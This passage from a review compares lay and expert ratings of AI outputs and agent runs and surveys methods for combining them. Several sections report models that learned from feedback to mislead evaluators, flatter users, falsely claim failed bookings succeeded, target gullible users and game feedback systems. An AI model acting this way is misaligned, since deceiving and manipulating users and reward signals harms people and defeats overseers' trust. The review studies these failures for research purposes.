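| Soothing | 0.27 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Reframing | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Endorsing | 0.08 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.41 |

For soothing and reframing, agreement reached almost 80% of the ceiling, so noise explains much of the gap but perhaps not all of it. For endorsing, agreement was above the ceiling, which would be impossible if the reliabilities were exact. But they are rough estimates from few raters, the agreement statistics are not quite correlations, and the 60 responses that experts rated included extra cases with high and low endorsement. Although a single lay rating of endorsement is almost useless, the safest reading is that the two groups show no sign of ranking endorsement in systematically different ways.

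Chi and colleagues emphasise that a majority of lay raters detected only 60% of the cases of endorsement that both experts had marked, compared with 86% for soothing. But the majority also saw soothing in 41% of the cases where both experts saw none, compared with 14% for endorsement. Subtracting these false-alarm rates from the detection rates gives 45 percentage points for soothing and 46 for endorsement. Lay raters were about equally good at telling whether each was present, but needed stronger evidence to mark endorsement than soothing, which the latent-quality model represents as a different cut-point. The 60% figure is based on only 30 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 75%.

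Lay raters also found friend-style and therapist-style responses about equally helpful, although the friend-style responses contained more endorsement. The experts didn't rate helpfulness, so the study can't show whether they would have scored it differently.

### Medicine

Asking raters only about overall quality can miss differences between users and experts. In *Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education*, physicians and patients rated the same set of answers about inflammatory bowel disease, written by doctors or ChatGPT. Neither group saw a difference in overall quality, and both found ChatGPT's answers more complete. But physicians considered the doctors' answers more accurate, while patients considered ChatGPT's more accurate. Both differences in accuracy ratings were small, roughly 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations if the doctors' and ChatGPT's answers got similar numbers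 of ratings.

In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a beginner, an advanced evaluator and an expert each judged the same 70 pairs of answers about medicines. All three preferred the physician's answer to the chatbot's in at least 97% of cases. They agreed much less about errors. The beginner found false information in 46% of the chatbot's answers, the advanced evaluator in 33% and the expert in 56%. With only one person at each level, these differences may reflect how strict each person was rather than their expertise, especially as the beginner found false information more often than the advanced evaluator. Their agreement on preference is also weak evidence of how they would have compared answers of similar quality.

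*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) tested advice for people whose abusers use technology against them, for example to track them. Participants' ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts had called perfect and those they had called imperfect. But participants agreed poorly with each other (intraclass correlation below 0.4), and experts had called only 22 answers perfect, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Participants also rated how confident they felt about following the advice and how difficult it would be, which the experts did not judge.

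*Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, a study of answers to questions about weight-loss surgery, has a similar mismatch between what its expert and its patients rated. One specialist rated the answers for quality, accuracy and comprehensiveness, while 189 patients rated them for clarity, empathy and completeness. About 65% of the patients preferred the LLM's answers and 19% preferred the physicians'. Only the specialist's comprehensiveness rating and the patients' completeness rating measure similar things, which limits how well the study can compare the two groups.

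Lay people and experts can also agree. In a study by Ayers and colleagues, health professionals rated 78.5% of ChatGPT's answers to patients good or very good, compared with 22.1% of physicians' answers, according to the review *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*. Online participants in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* also rated the chatbot's responses higher in quality and empathy. They gave higher empathy ratings when they believed a physician had written the response, so when lay and expert ratings are compared, both groups need the same information about who wrote the responses.

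### Law and coding

In law, the evidence comes from separate studies of lay people and experts. In Salinas et al. (2026), sixteen law professors made 2,918 blind comparisons of answers to contract law questions and rated the LLMs' answers far above those of their peers. Lay people also favoured an LLM's legal advice over a lawyer's in the experiments in *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke et al., 2024). Both groups preferred the LLMs' answers, but they judged different texts, so the results don't measure how far the groups differ.

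In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) tested whether lay users notice flaws that the researchers had found. Ten marketing and sales professionals without programming experience read plain-language explanations of eight AI-generated data analyses. The researchers warned them that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to the three best performers. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. All ten missed some of the flaws that could have led to bad business decisions. When the researchers split the explanation into clear steps for a new group, eight of nine noticed the untested prices, so presentation can change the size of the gap between users and experts. Participants listed flaws but gave no scores, so the study didn't measure how much a missed flaw would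 have raised a rating.

General opinions are a poor substitute for scores of particular outputs. In a survey for *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), non-programmers, novices and professional programmers all gave a median answer of four when asked whether AI-generated code is clean and high-quality. The groups might still disagree about a particular program, because a non-programmer can believe that AI code often has hidden faults without being able to find them.

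The MultiPref dataset is better designed for measuring the gap on chatbot responses. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes it as 10,461 pairs of responses, each judged by two crowd workers and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject. An analyst can therefore check whether crowd workers agree less with experts than experts agree with each other. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that annotators had opposing preferences in about 39% of the pairs. But *ResponseRank* uses labels that combine all four judgements by majority vote, and it drops ties. If both experts prefer one response and both crowd workers prefer the other, the vote is tied, so this method would drop the pairs where the gap is widest.

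### Agents

None of these comparisons had lay users and domain experts score the same agent runs. The closest evidence compares people's satisfaction ratings to an automatic check of the result. In *GAUGE* (2026), a human panel rated conversations between agents and simulated users on a seven-point scale. The agent had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations that the panel rated as satisfied (at least five points). The share was 24.1% for retail tasks and 62.1% for airline tasks, the category that includes the flight example. One transcript that broke off mid-task still scored 4.6.

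An automatic check can show whether the agent changed a booking, but a specialist would also consider whether the booking was sensible. The panel's error rate therefore doesn't measure the gap between annotators and experts. The panel members also judged someone else's conversation, and a real traveller with a missing refund might rate the agent more harshly.

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) collected ratings from people using coding agents for their own work. Satisfaction was 7.8% lower with GPT-5 than with Claude Sonnet 4, and differences in human ratings did not always match differences on seven benchmarks. Only expert ratings of the same sessions could show whether the users or the benchmarks were closer to an expert's view. A developer could collect such ratings by having two experienced programmers independently score a random sample of sessions like these on the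 users' scale.

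## Why users and experts differ and what an agent learns from it

The traveller gave the flight run five stars and the specialist gave it two. The traveller may have been unable to check the refund, or the confident summary may have swayed her. She may have rated how easy the evening was, while the specialist considered the refund that would never arrive. The traveller may also be more trusting than most people. An agent trained on her rating learns something different in each case, so it helps to examine the causes separately. Most experiments that separate them concern single responses, and those from before 2025 used models that are now far out of date.

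### Raters who can't check the work

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what a model learns from the judgements of people short of time. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually with a reward model.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. They rated their confidence that the output was correct on a five-level scale from 0% to 100%, and the researchers counted anything above 50% as approval.

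For the stories, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, a specific one trained on judgements of similar arguments and a general one trained on chatbot preferences. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they imitated how evaluators had checked programs in a pilot study. Those evaluators had run an average of 2.4 simple tests on each program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

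| | Stories, specific reward model | Stories, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed. If we treat it as constant, we can work out from the first two rows where the new approvals went. The change in approval is the change in wrong approvals plus the change in right ones, and the change in the error rate is the change in wrong approvals minus the change in right ones. For programs, approval and the error rate both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all the additional approvals went to faulty programs. For stories with the specific reward model, wrong approvals rose by 10.8 points and right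 ones fell by 4.8, so evaluators also rejected more correct answers than before.

Training had rewarded outputs that passed a quick check. The model invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. Its faulty programs passed the evaluators' own tests and were harder to read, which made evaluators rely on those tests more. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540), so carelessness doesn't explain their errors. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its wrong outputs misled people far less often.

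The evaluators who judged programs were computer science and electronics students with Python experience, not laypeople, so the problem was a lack of time and evidence more than a lack of competence. A travel specialist with three minutes and only the agent's summary might well approve the flight run too.

The five confidence levels captured some useful doubt. After training, when evaluators approved faulty programs, they mostly did so with 75% confidence rather than 100%. Splitting the ratings at 50% loses this difference, but a developer who kept the grades could have someone else review the uncertain cases. For the stories, however, evaluators more often approved wrong answers with full confidence, and a finer scale would not have helped in those cases.

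Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the experiment. The training software had cut the stories so short that, according to GPT-4o, 86–88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward model never received the story. A model trained this way can learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones. The software also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

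Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but used full stories, step-by-step reasoning and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% along with the reward. When they hid most of the text again, accuracy stayed near chance as the reward rose, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to learn the task, while the newer model or the added reasoning must partly explain why accuracy no longer fell. They repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not use human evaluators.

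The study by Wen and colleagues is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, where developers try to give the model and its reward model enough information. But agents often work under the conditions that Chandna and colleagues criticise. For example, a traveller who reads a summary of bookings she can't inspect is like a reward model that scores arguments about a story without access to the story.

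### Confidence, length and tone

Even raters who could check the facts may judge by something easier to see. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed several chatbots to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. One group of crowd workers marked, yes or no, whether each answer contained particular kinds of error, and another rated overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves, in place of experts.

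The crowd workers missed many factual errors, and they missed more in authoritative answers than in cautious ones. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in ordinary ones, apparently because the cautious answers were shorter and claimed less, but the crowd workers thought the cautious answers contained more. The crowd workers judged errors on a binary scale, which did not prevent a confident tone from influencing their ratings.

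Overall quality ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive an answer sounded. This doesn't prove that assertiveness raised the ratings, because good answers may also sound more confident. In a separate analysis of 900 outputs, refusing to answer lowered ratings the most. Factual errors, which take more work to notice than a refusal, had much less weight.

An agent that trains on such ratings could learn that "Your refund is on its way" gets a higher rating than "I could not submit the refund form". Hosking and colleagues have only preliminary evidence that training has this effect. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got the same quality ratings.

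Length can have a similar effect. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singhal and others in which a model trained on upvotes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange began to write long answers of lower quality.

These results come from 2023 models, but manner still affects how people rate newer ones. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They told one to put accuracy before agreement, one to be gently supportive, and one to agree with the user even when that contradicted the facts. The fourth had no such instructions. About 400 people either discussed policy questions with one version or had it comment on emails they had written.

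Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but the final emails were of similar quality whichever version had commented on them. With only about 50 people per version in each task, the study could have missed a small difference.

In a separate test on factual questions, a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the version without instructions 59.6% and the agreeable version 8.7%. Participants had marked down a way of talking that goes with resisting wrong answers, but they never saw this test, so they did not knowingly reward wrong answers. A developer who trained on their ratings would still train the model away from its most accurate version.

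### Satisfaction now and consequences later

A user who rates an agent immediately can only report how she feels at that moment. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to please users. It flattered them, agreed with their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

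OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, and also changed the model's memory and training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

A small change in weights can have a large effect. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than an honest one on the main reward but 0.5 higher on the thumbs reward. If the thumbs reward has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the flattering answer gets the higher total reward when 0.5w > 0.2(1 − w), or when w is above about 29%. Raising w from 25% to 30% would therefore switch training from discouraging flattery to encouraging it.

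Before the release, OpenAI's automatic tests looked good, and so did the thumbs ratings and usage data from a small group of users who tried the update. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI followed the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The experts were right to object, but they complained about tone and style and did not identify the problem as sycophancy. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy.

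OpenAI wrote in its first account, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account includes figures, and OpenAI had changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments on how flattery affects users and their ratings in conversations about personal conflicts. People rated a sycophantic AI's responses 0.38 points higher in quality than a non-sycophantic AI's, and said they were more likely to return, by 0.51 points. They also felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 1.08 points, and were less willing to repair the relationship, by 0.53 points. A counsellor scoring the same conversations would probably care most about these last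 two effects, which the quality rating doesn't reflect.

More flattery doesn't always increase users' trust, though. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), participants evaluated responses that ranged from critical to extremely sycophantic. Trust and perceived competence were higher for neutral or affirmative responses than for critical ones, but fell again for sycophantic ones. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) reports average trust of 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that agreed with the user and 4.56 for one that disagreed.

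Naveed and Fain's results fit this pattern. Neither of their flattering versions got significantly better ratings than the version without special instructions, but that version already agreed with users' stated views on 71.7% of the questions in one benchmark. Users seem to lower their ratings for disagreement more than they raise them for open flattery. An agent trained on such ratings is therefore likely to learn to be mildly agreeable, which is harder for a developer to notice than the behaviour of the withdrawn GPT-4o update.

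Asking users directly about flattery gets better information. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.3 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones. But recognising flattery may not stop it from influencing people. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports that labels changed how people saw a sycophantic chatbot without reducing its effect on them. A user who knows that an agent is flattering her may still rate its advice highly.

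Ratings collected at the end of a conversation miss effects that appear later. According to *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), sycophantic AI gradually changes how people experience contact with other people.

Thumbs ratings from real conversations with Anthropic's Claude suggest that users notice some kinds of harm but not others. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions had a higher share of thumbs up than conversations in general. The share was substantially lower than average when users' value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, but it was still higher than average when users had come to hold distorted beliefs.

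This is likely because people can regret something they did, but not a false belief they still hold. In the same way, the traveller will change her mind about the agent when she looks for the refund on her bank statement. If she never looks, she may keep recommending the agent.

### Users who are easier to win over

If some people are more easily misled than others, an agent can learn to treat them differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with KTO on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users.

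One of their settings closely resembles the flight example. A user asks an assistant to book a trip, and the booking tool returns an error that she can't see. The simulated users tended to give a thumbs down when the assistant mentioned the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded. In other cases it carried on as if it had never tried to book, or tried to discourage the user with remarks such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

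Here all users lacked the same information. Williams and colleagues studied differences between users in simulated therapy conversations, where people wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Most gave a thumbs up for good advice, but some gave it for encouragement. Even when only 2% did so, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged only them. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or dependent on the therapist, but the model also learned to target them when the descriptions did not mention gullibility.

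A simple example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose 2% of users rate encouragement +1 and good advice −1, and everyone else does the reverse. A model that treats all users alike averages −0.96 for encouragement and +0.96 for good advice, so it learns to give good advice. A model that can tell the groups apart gets +1 from everyone by encouraging the 2% and advising the rest. The share of thumbs up rises only from 98% to 100%, which a developer would take for a small improvement in quality.

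Williams and colleagues tried two remedies:

- They mixed data from safety training into the thumbs data. Even when this made up 75% of the total, the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting hardly decreased, although the model did better on safety tests.
- They had GPT-4o-mini remove conversations with harmful responses before training. This stopped the booking assistant from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of them.

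For the second remedy, they compared a filter that gave a yes-or-no verdict on harm with one that graded harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2. Neither was clearly better across the settings. A filter on any scale will miss text that looks harmless, such as a remark about the weather in New York.

Standard sycophancy tests often showed no change after training. The model that targeted 2% of therapy users scored the same as before because the tests contained few of the cues that triggered its harmful behaviour. To detect this behaviour, a developer would have to look at conversations with the kinds of users the model trained on.

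This study also used an earlier generation of models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters. Its result depends on how the simulated users gave thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which Williams and colleagues call unrealistic in one of their settings. Real deployments have since confirmed part of the result, that models can learn to exploit the way a company collects feedback from users. Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye to get heart reactions, and Cursor's coding agent learned to make broken tool calls to avoid bad scores. Neither case shows a model singling out gullible people.

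Paid annotators are safer than users in one respect, because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will score it and can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. A user reveals a lot about herself during a task, and an agent with memory may also have information about her from earlier tasks, so it could learn to tailor its tricks to her.

### What users know and experts don't

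Users have information that nobody else has, even though the experiments so far make them look like poor judges. The traveller knows that she wanted to be home for her daughter's birthday, and that the airport on the new ticket is two hours from her house. A programmer knows whether the agent's code ran on her machine. A specialist reading the record of a run can miss all of this.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, measured how much users' comments help a model correct its answers. In the first part, they had a language model plant an error in each of 500 answers, mostly on mathematics and programming, in four different ways. For example, the model removed the condition from a database command, so that the command deleted all users instead of only inactive ones. The model also wrote short comments like those a user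 might type. Another model then revised each faulty answer, once with the comment and once without.

In the second part, the researchers took real comments from 1,000 cases in collections of chatbot conversations. The table shows how often the revisions fixed the problem.

| Model that revised the answer | Planted errors, without and with comment | Real conversations, without and with comment |
|---|---|---|
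| Gemini 3 Flash | 86%, 96% | 70%, 89% |
| Qwen3-8B (smaller) | 49%, 81% | 26%, 53% |

These figures for planted errors come from comments that explained how to fix the problem. The researchers also tested comments that said only that the answer was wrong, which carry the same information as a thumbs down. Those raised the share of fixed errors by about 3 percentage points for Gemini and 10 for Qwen, roughly a third of the gain from a full explanation.

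Don-Yehiya and colleagues then had a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge which of the two revisions was better. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions of real answers, it preferred the one made without the user's comment in 55% of cases and the one made with it in 33%. This preference may have been reasonable when both revisions fixed the problem, so the researchers looked only at cases where just the revision made with the comment had fixed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose that revision in 55% of these cases for planted errors and in only 34% for real conversations.

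The revisions made without comments contained more changes to tone, formatting and conciseness, and fewer to facts and logic. The judge seems to have preferred this polish, much as the crowd workers in 2023 preferred confident answers. The judge was also less accurate on problems that a model could fix only with a comment. When Gemini 3 Flash judged Qwen's revisions, it chose the fixed answer in 88% of cases where Qwen could fix the problem with or without the comment, but in 72% of cases where Qwen needed the comment. A developer who uses an LLM judge to decide whether user feedback is worth collecting could therefore discard feedback where it is most useful.

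This evidence is good for planted errors, where the right answer was known and a human check agreed well with the automatic one (kappa of 0.81). The result for real conversations is much less certain, because the two checks agreed poorly (kappa of 0.24) and a revision counted as successful if it did what the user had asked. If the user was wrong, a model that gave in would have counted as a success, even though a judge that preferred the other answer would have been right.

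The researchers had also removed comments that reflected only personal wishes. In one example, a user asked for a pasta recipe and later added that it should be vegan. A language model classified only 48% of the real comments as applicable to everyone who asked the same question. Many of the rest are of little use for training a general model, but they show what that particular user wanted. An expert cook could give the first recipe full marks without knowing that the user needed a vegan one.

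These comments all concerned single responses. On agent runs, users may have a larger advantage in judging the outcome, since they live with it, but a larger disadvantage in judging the steps, which they rarely see. OpenAI wrote in its account of the GPT-4o update that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, while users' feedback can sometimes favour agreeable answers. For example, a traveller who complains that her new flight doesn't exist is probably right, but her thumbs up is weak evidence that the agent handled her refund correctly.

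### Lay errors, expert blind spots and different goals

A developer can find out what kind of disagreement two raters have by giving each one the other's information and asking for a new score. The table shows how this works in three invented disputes about a rebooking.

| Dispute | What the developer reveals | Result | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The traveller gives five stars although the refund is missing | The refund status, to the traveller | She lowers her score | Lay error |
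| The specialist marks the agent down for an expensive flight | The traveller's wish to be home for a birthday, to the specialist | She raises her score | Expert blind spot |
| The traveller prefers a friendly agent, the specialist a brief one | Everything, to both | Neither changes her score | Different goals |

Most of the differences in the first two groups of experiments come from raters getting a fact wrong. Evaluators approved faulty programs, and crowd workers missed false statements because they sounded confident. Calling these "lay errors" is slightly unfair, since experienced programmers made the same mistakes when they had ten minutes. Raters need more evidence and more time to avoid these mistakes, and professionals who have neither do no better.

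There is less evidence for expert blind spots. The vegan pasta example shows that they must exist, and OpenAI's testers show that experts can sense a fault without identifying it. But the researchers in these studies never told human experts what the user had wanted and measured how often they changed their scores. Researchers usually treat the expert's score as the truth, so they count every expert mistake as a user mistake.

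Users may like flattery because they are mistaken or because their goals differ from an expert's. A user who believes she is right in a quarrel because an AI agreed with her may be mistaken. A user who recognises the flattery and still likes it has a different goal from a counsellor, and so does someone who prefers a polite agent to a blunt one when both produce the same email. More information won't settle a difference in goals, so the developer has to decide whose goal the agent should serve. For tone, that will usually be the user's.

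Switching to a binary scale removes none of these differences, since both OpenAI's update and the simulated booking assistant learned from thumbs.

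## Combining user ratings with expert ratings

A developer has good reason to collect scores from both users, who know what they wanted, and experts, who know what the agent should have done. The simplest way to combine them is to treat the expert's score as the truth and correct the users' scores to match. This method is only as reliable as the agreement among experts, which varies greatly between questions.

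### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists each rated the same 360 single chatbot responses to invented messages about mental health problems. They scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm. They first spent 90 minutes going through the scales and practising together.

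The three psychiatrists still agreed poorly. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was between 0.09 and 0.30, depending on the factor, and averaging all three raters' scores raised it only to between 0.22 and 0.56. Their scores differed most on responses about hallucinations and suicide (0.60 points from the panel's average), followed by self-harm (0.57), and least on ADHD (0.46). The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small.

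The largest gap between two psychiatrists' averages was 1.69 points, on a factor called "boundaries and ethical disclaimers". Psychiatrist A averaged 3.82 and psychiatrist C averaged 2.13. In interviews afterwards, C said they gave a high grade only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

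The interviews also showed that the raters had different priorities. Rater A first asked whether a response could hurt someone. Rater B asked whether it would encourage the person to seek help, since a safe but cold answer may make them close the chat. Rater C paid most attention to the user's culture and circumstances. Jafari and colleagues conclude that these are disagreements of principle, which more training or discussion would not resolve.

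The interviews support this explanation, but the statistics are less clear. Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues take as a sign that some psychiatrists systematically scored high where others scored low. A constant difference in strictness can also make alpha negative. If one rater gave every response a 2, another a 3 and a third a 4, alpha would be about −0.5, even though they never ranked two responses in opposite orders. Rater C was close to this case, giving a 2 to 92% of responses.

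The study also had only three raters, and none of them scored the same response twice, so it can't show how much of the disagreement was random. The paper describes 5 as the best score on every factor but later treats high scores on the harm factors as meaning more harm, so it is unclear whether C, who gave the highest harm scores, saw the most danger or the least.

A practical remedy could be to turn C's rule into a yes-or-no question: "Does the response say that it comes from an AI?" All three psychiatrists would probably agree on the answer. They would still disagree about how much it should matter, but the developer could see what they disagree about.

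### How well other experts agree

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of chatbots' medical answers. Physicians judged whether single responses met criteria such as advising emergency care when needed. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed 60,896 of these yes-or-no judgements by 186 physicians. In 22.5% of cases, the physicians disagreed about whether the response met the criterion.

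The physicians were unanimous in 77.5% of cases, but they answered "met" 77% of the time, so two of them would agree in about 65% of cases by chance. Since nearly all cases had two raters, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is roughly 0.36. That is not far above the psychiatrists' pooled intraclass correlation of 0.27.

HealthBench measures agreement with macro-F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). A grader who always answered "met" would match a physician 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of 0.44. Between physicians, macro-F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across medical themes. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached 0.71 as a grader, so it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

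The physicians disagreed in a different way from the psychiatrists. Consistent differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their answers, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 82% of the variation to the individual case, but this figure overstates disagreement. Their model has no separate term for the quality of each response, so the 82% includes differences in quality that both physicians noticed.

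The study's most useful finding is that physicians disagreed more often when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded (28.0% of cases) than when nothing was uncertain (13.2%). When the medicine was uncertain but the information was complete, they disagreed in only 13.4% of cases. Missing information explains just a small part of all disagreement, but developers can reduce that part.

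GDPval, also from OpenAI, covers professional work such as legal memos and spreadsheets. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had experts from the relevant occupation compare an AI's finished work with a human professional's. They scored a win for the AI as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and defined agreement between two experts' scores as

A = average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

so a tie against a win counts as half agreement. The experts reached 70.8%. Choosing at random among the three answers would give 56%, so they covered about a third of the distance from there to perfect agreement.

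*MKA* (2026), a test of agents on professional tasks, applies the same measure to pass/fail criteria, and its human raters agreed 99.8% of the time. The criteria were factual, such as whether a computed value was correct or a required field was present. Two good lawyers can prefer different memos but should agree on whether a number is right, so the contrast with GDPval has little to do with the raters' competence.

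Agreement among people who grade exams and coursework varies just as widely. *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.949 among three graders of students' answers in a Linux exam. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), only 46.7% of pairs of scores for business tasks fell within ten percentage points of each other, but each grader had written their own marking scheme.

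### Averaging and estimating each rater's accuracy

The traveller's five stars and the specialist's two average to 3.5, a score neither rater would give. A reader could take 3.5 to mean a decent run with a small flaw, but the refund is missing. Averaging makes sense when raters are trying to measure the same thing and their errors are independent. When they apply different standards, the average is a compromise between those standards that nobody chose, which is why Jafari and colleagues call averaging a policy decision.

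The Dawid–Skene model (1979) gives more weight to more accurate raters. It assumes that each run is truly good or bad, and that each rater has a fixed probability of approving a good run and another of approving a bad run. The values in the table are invented.

| Rater | Approves a good run | Approves a bad run |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller | 95% | 60% |
| Specialist | 90% | 10% |

If 60% of runs are good, the odds that a run is good are 1.5 before anyone rates it. The traveller's approval multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.60 = 1.58. The specialist's rejection multiplies them by 0.10/0.90 = 0.11. The final odds are 0.26, or a 21% chance that the run is good. A rejection by the traveller would have changed the odds far more than her approval did, dividing them by eight.

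The developer usually doesn't know these probabilities, so she estimates them along with the verdicts. She starts by treating the majority vote as the truth and counts how often each rater disagrees with it. She then recalculates the chance that each run is good, giving more weight to the raters who seem accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

Fitting this model requires at least three raters per run. The unknowns are two probabilities for each rater and the share of good runs. With one traveller and one specialist, there are five unknowns, but the four possible combinations of verdicts give only three independent frequencies. Three raters give seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns. Since most customers rate only once, the developer also has to assume that all travellers share the same two probabilities.

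Like the Spearman–Brown formula, the model assumes that raters make independent mistakes. If five travellers approve the flight run after reading the same false summary and the specialist rejects it, the calculated chance that the run is good is still 62%. The initial majority vote would also treat such runs as good, making the specialist look inaccurate. To prevent this, the developer can include runs whose true result she has checked and use them to set the raters' probabilities.

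### Keeping the distribution of opinions

The Dawid–Skene model also can't represent two raters who disagree but are both right. If three psychiatrists have different standards, the developer can store all three scores instead of one. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend this for evaluation because it distinguishes a model that is wrong from one that agrees with a minority of physicians. In training, a reward model can predict the whole distribution of expert ratings, such as "60% of experts would pass this run".

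Estimating a distribution takes more raters than estimating an average, but a trained method can reduce the number. Kagrecha and colleagues had 39 crowd workers in Thailand answer 1,020 questions about social attitudes on an 11-point scale. They used two methods to predict the distribution of 19 workers' answers from the answers of up to 20 others. The first, regularised averaging, pulled the observed distribution towards a typical one. The second, a neural network, learned from earlier questions how each person's answers relate to everyone else's.

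On a five-point scale, the network needed about 44% fewer people to match regularised averaging, for example 10 instead of 18. On a binary scale it still needed 17. To estimate what share of people score 3 or below, averaging uses only whether each person did. The network can also use each person's exact score, including how far below 3 it is, which binary answers don't provide. If a person who is usually harsh gives a 4, other people probably gave high scores too.

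The 44% saving applies to predicting a full distribution. With a measure closer to how developers train reward models, the saving on a five-point scale was 29%. Training the network also requires extra answers, which lowered the saving to 20% in the researchers' example of 10,000 questions. The researchers created the two-point and five-point data by merging levels of the 11-point scale, so people never answered on the shorter scales.

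These people gave opinions about society rather than rating AI outputs, and the same people answered every question. A company can't learn a customer's rating habits if each customer rates only one run. The method is better suited to a fixed panel of specialists, and it gives the developer a reason to collect their grades.

### Asking each group different questions

The scores are easier to combine if the developer doesn't ask both groups for the same overall verdict. She can train one model to predict whether a specialist would find the task complete and another to predict whether the traveller would be satisfied. For the flight run, the first would predict a fail and the second five stars. Both predictions can be correct, and together they identify runs where the user is happy with unfinished work, which are the runs that most need attention.

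PhysicianBench, a set of 100 tasks for agents that work with electronic health records, divides its questions similarly. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), programs check whether the agent left the record in the right state, and rubrics cover its reasoning and documentation. Disagreement over the quality of a note therefore can't affect the check on whether the agent ordered the right test.

The table divides the questions about the rebooking agent by who has the information to answer them.

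| Question | Who answers | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent submit the refund claim? | A program, or a specialist with access to the account | Yes or no |
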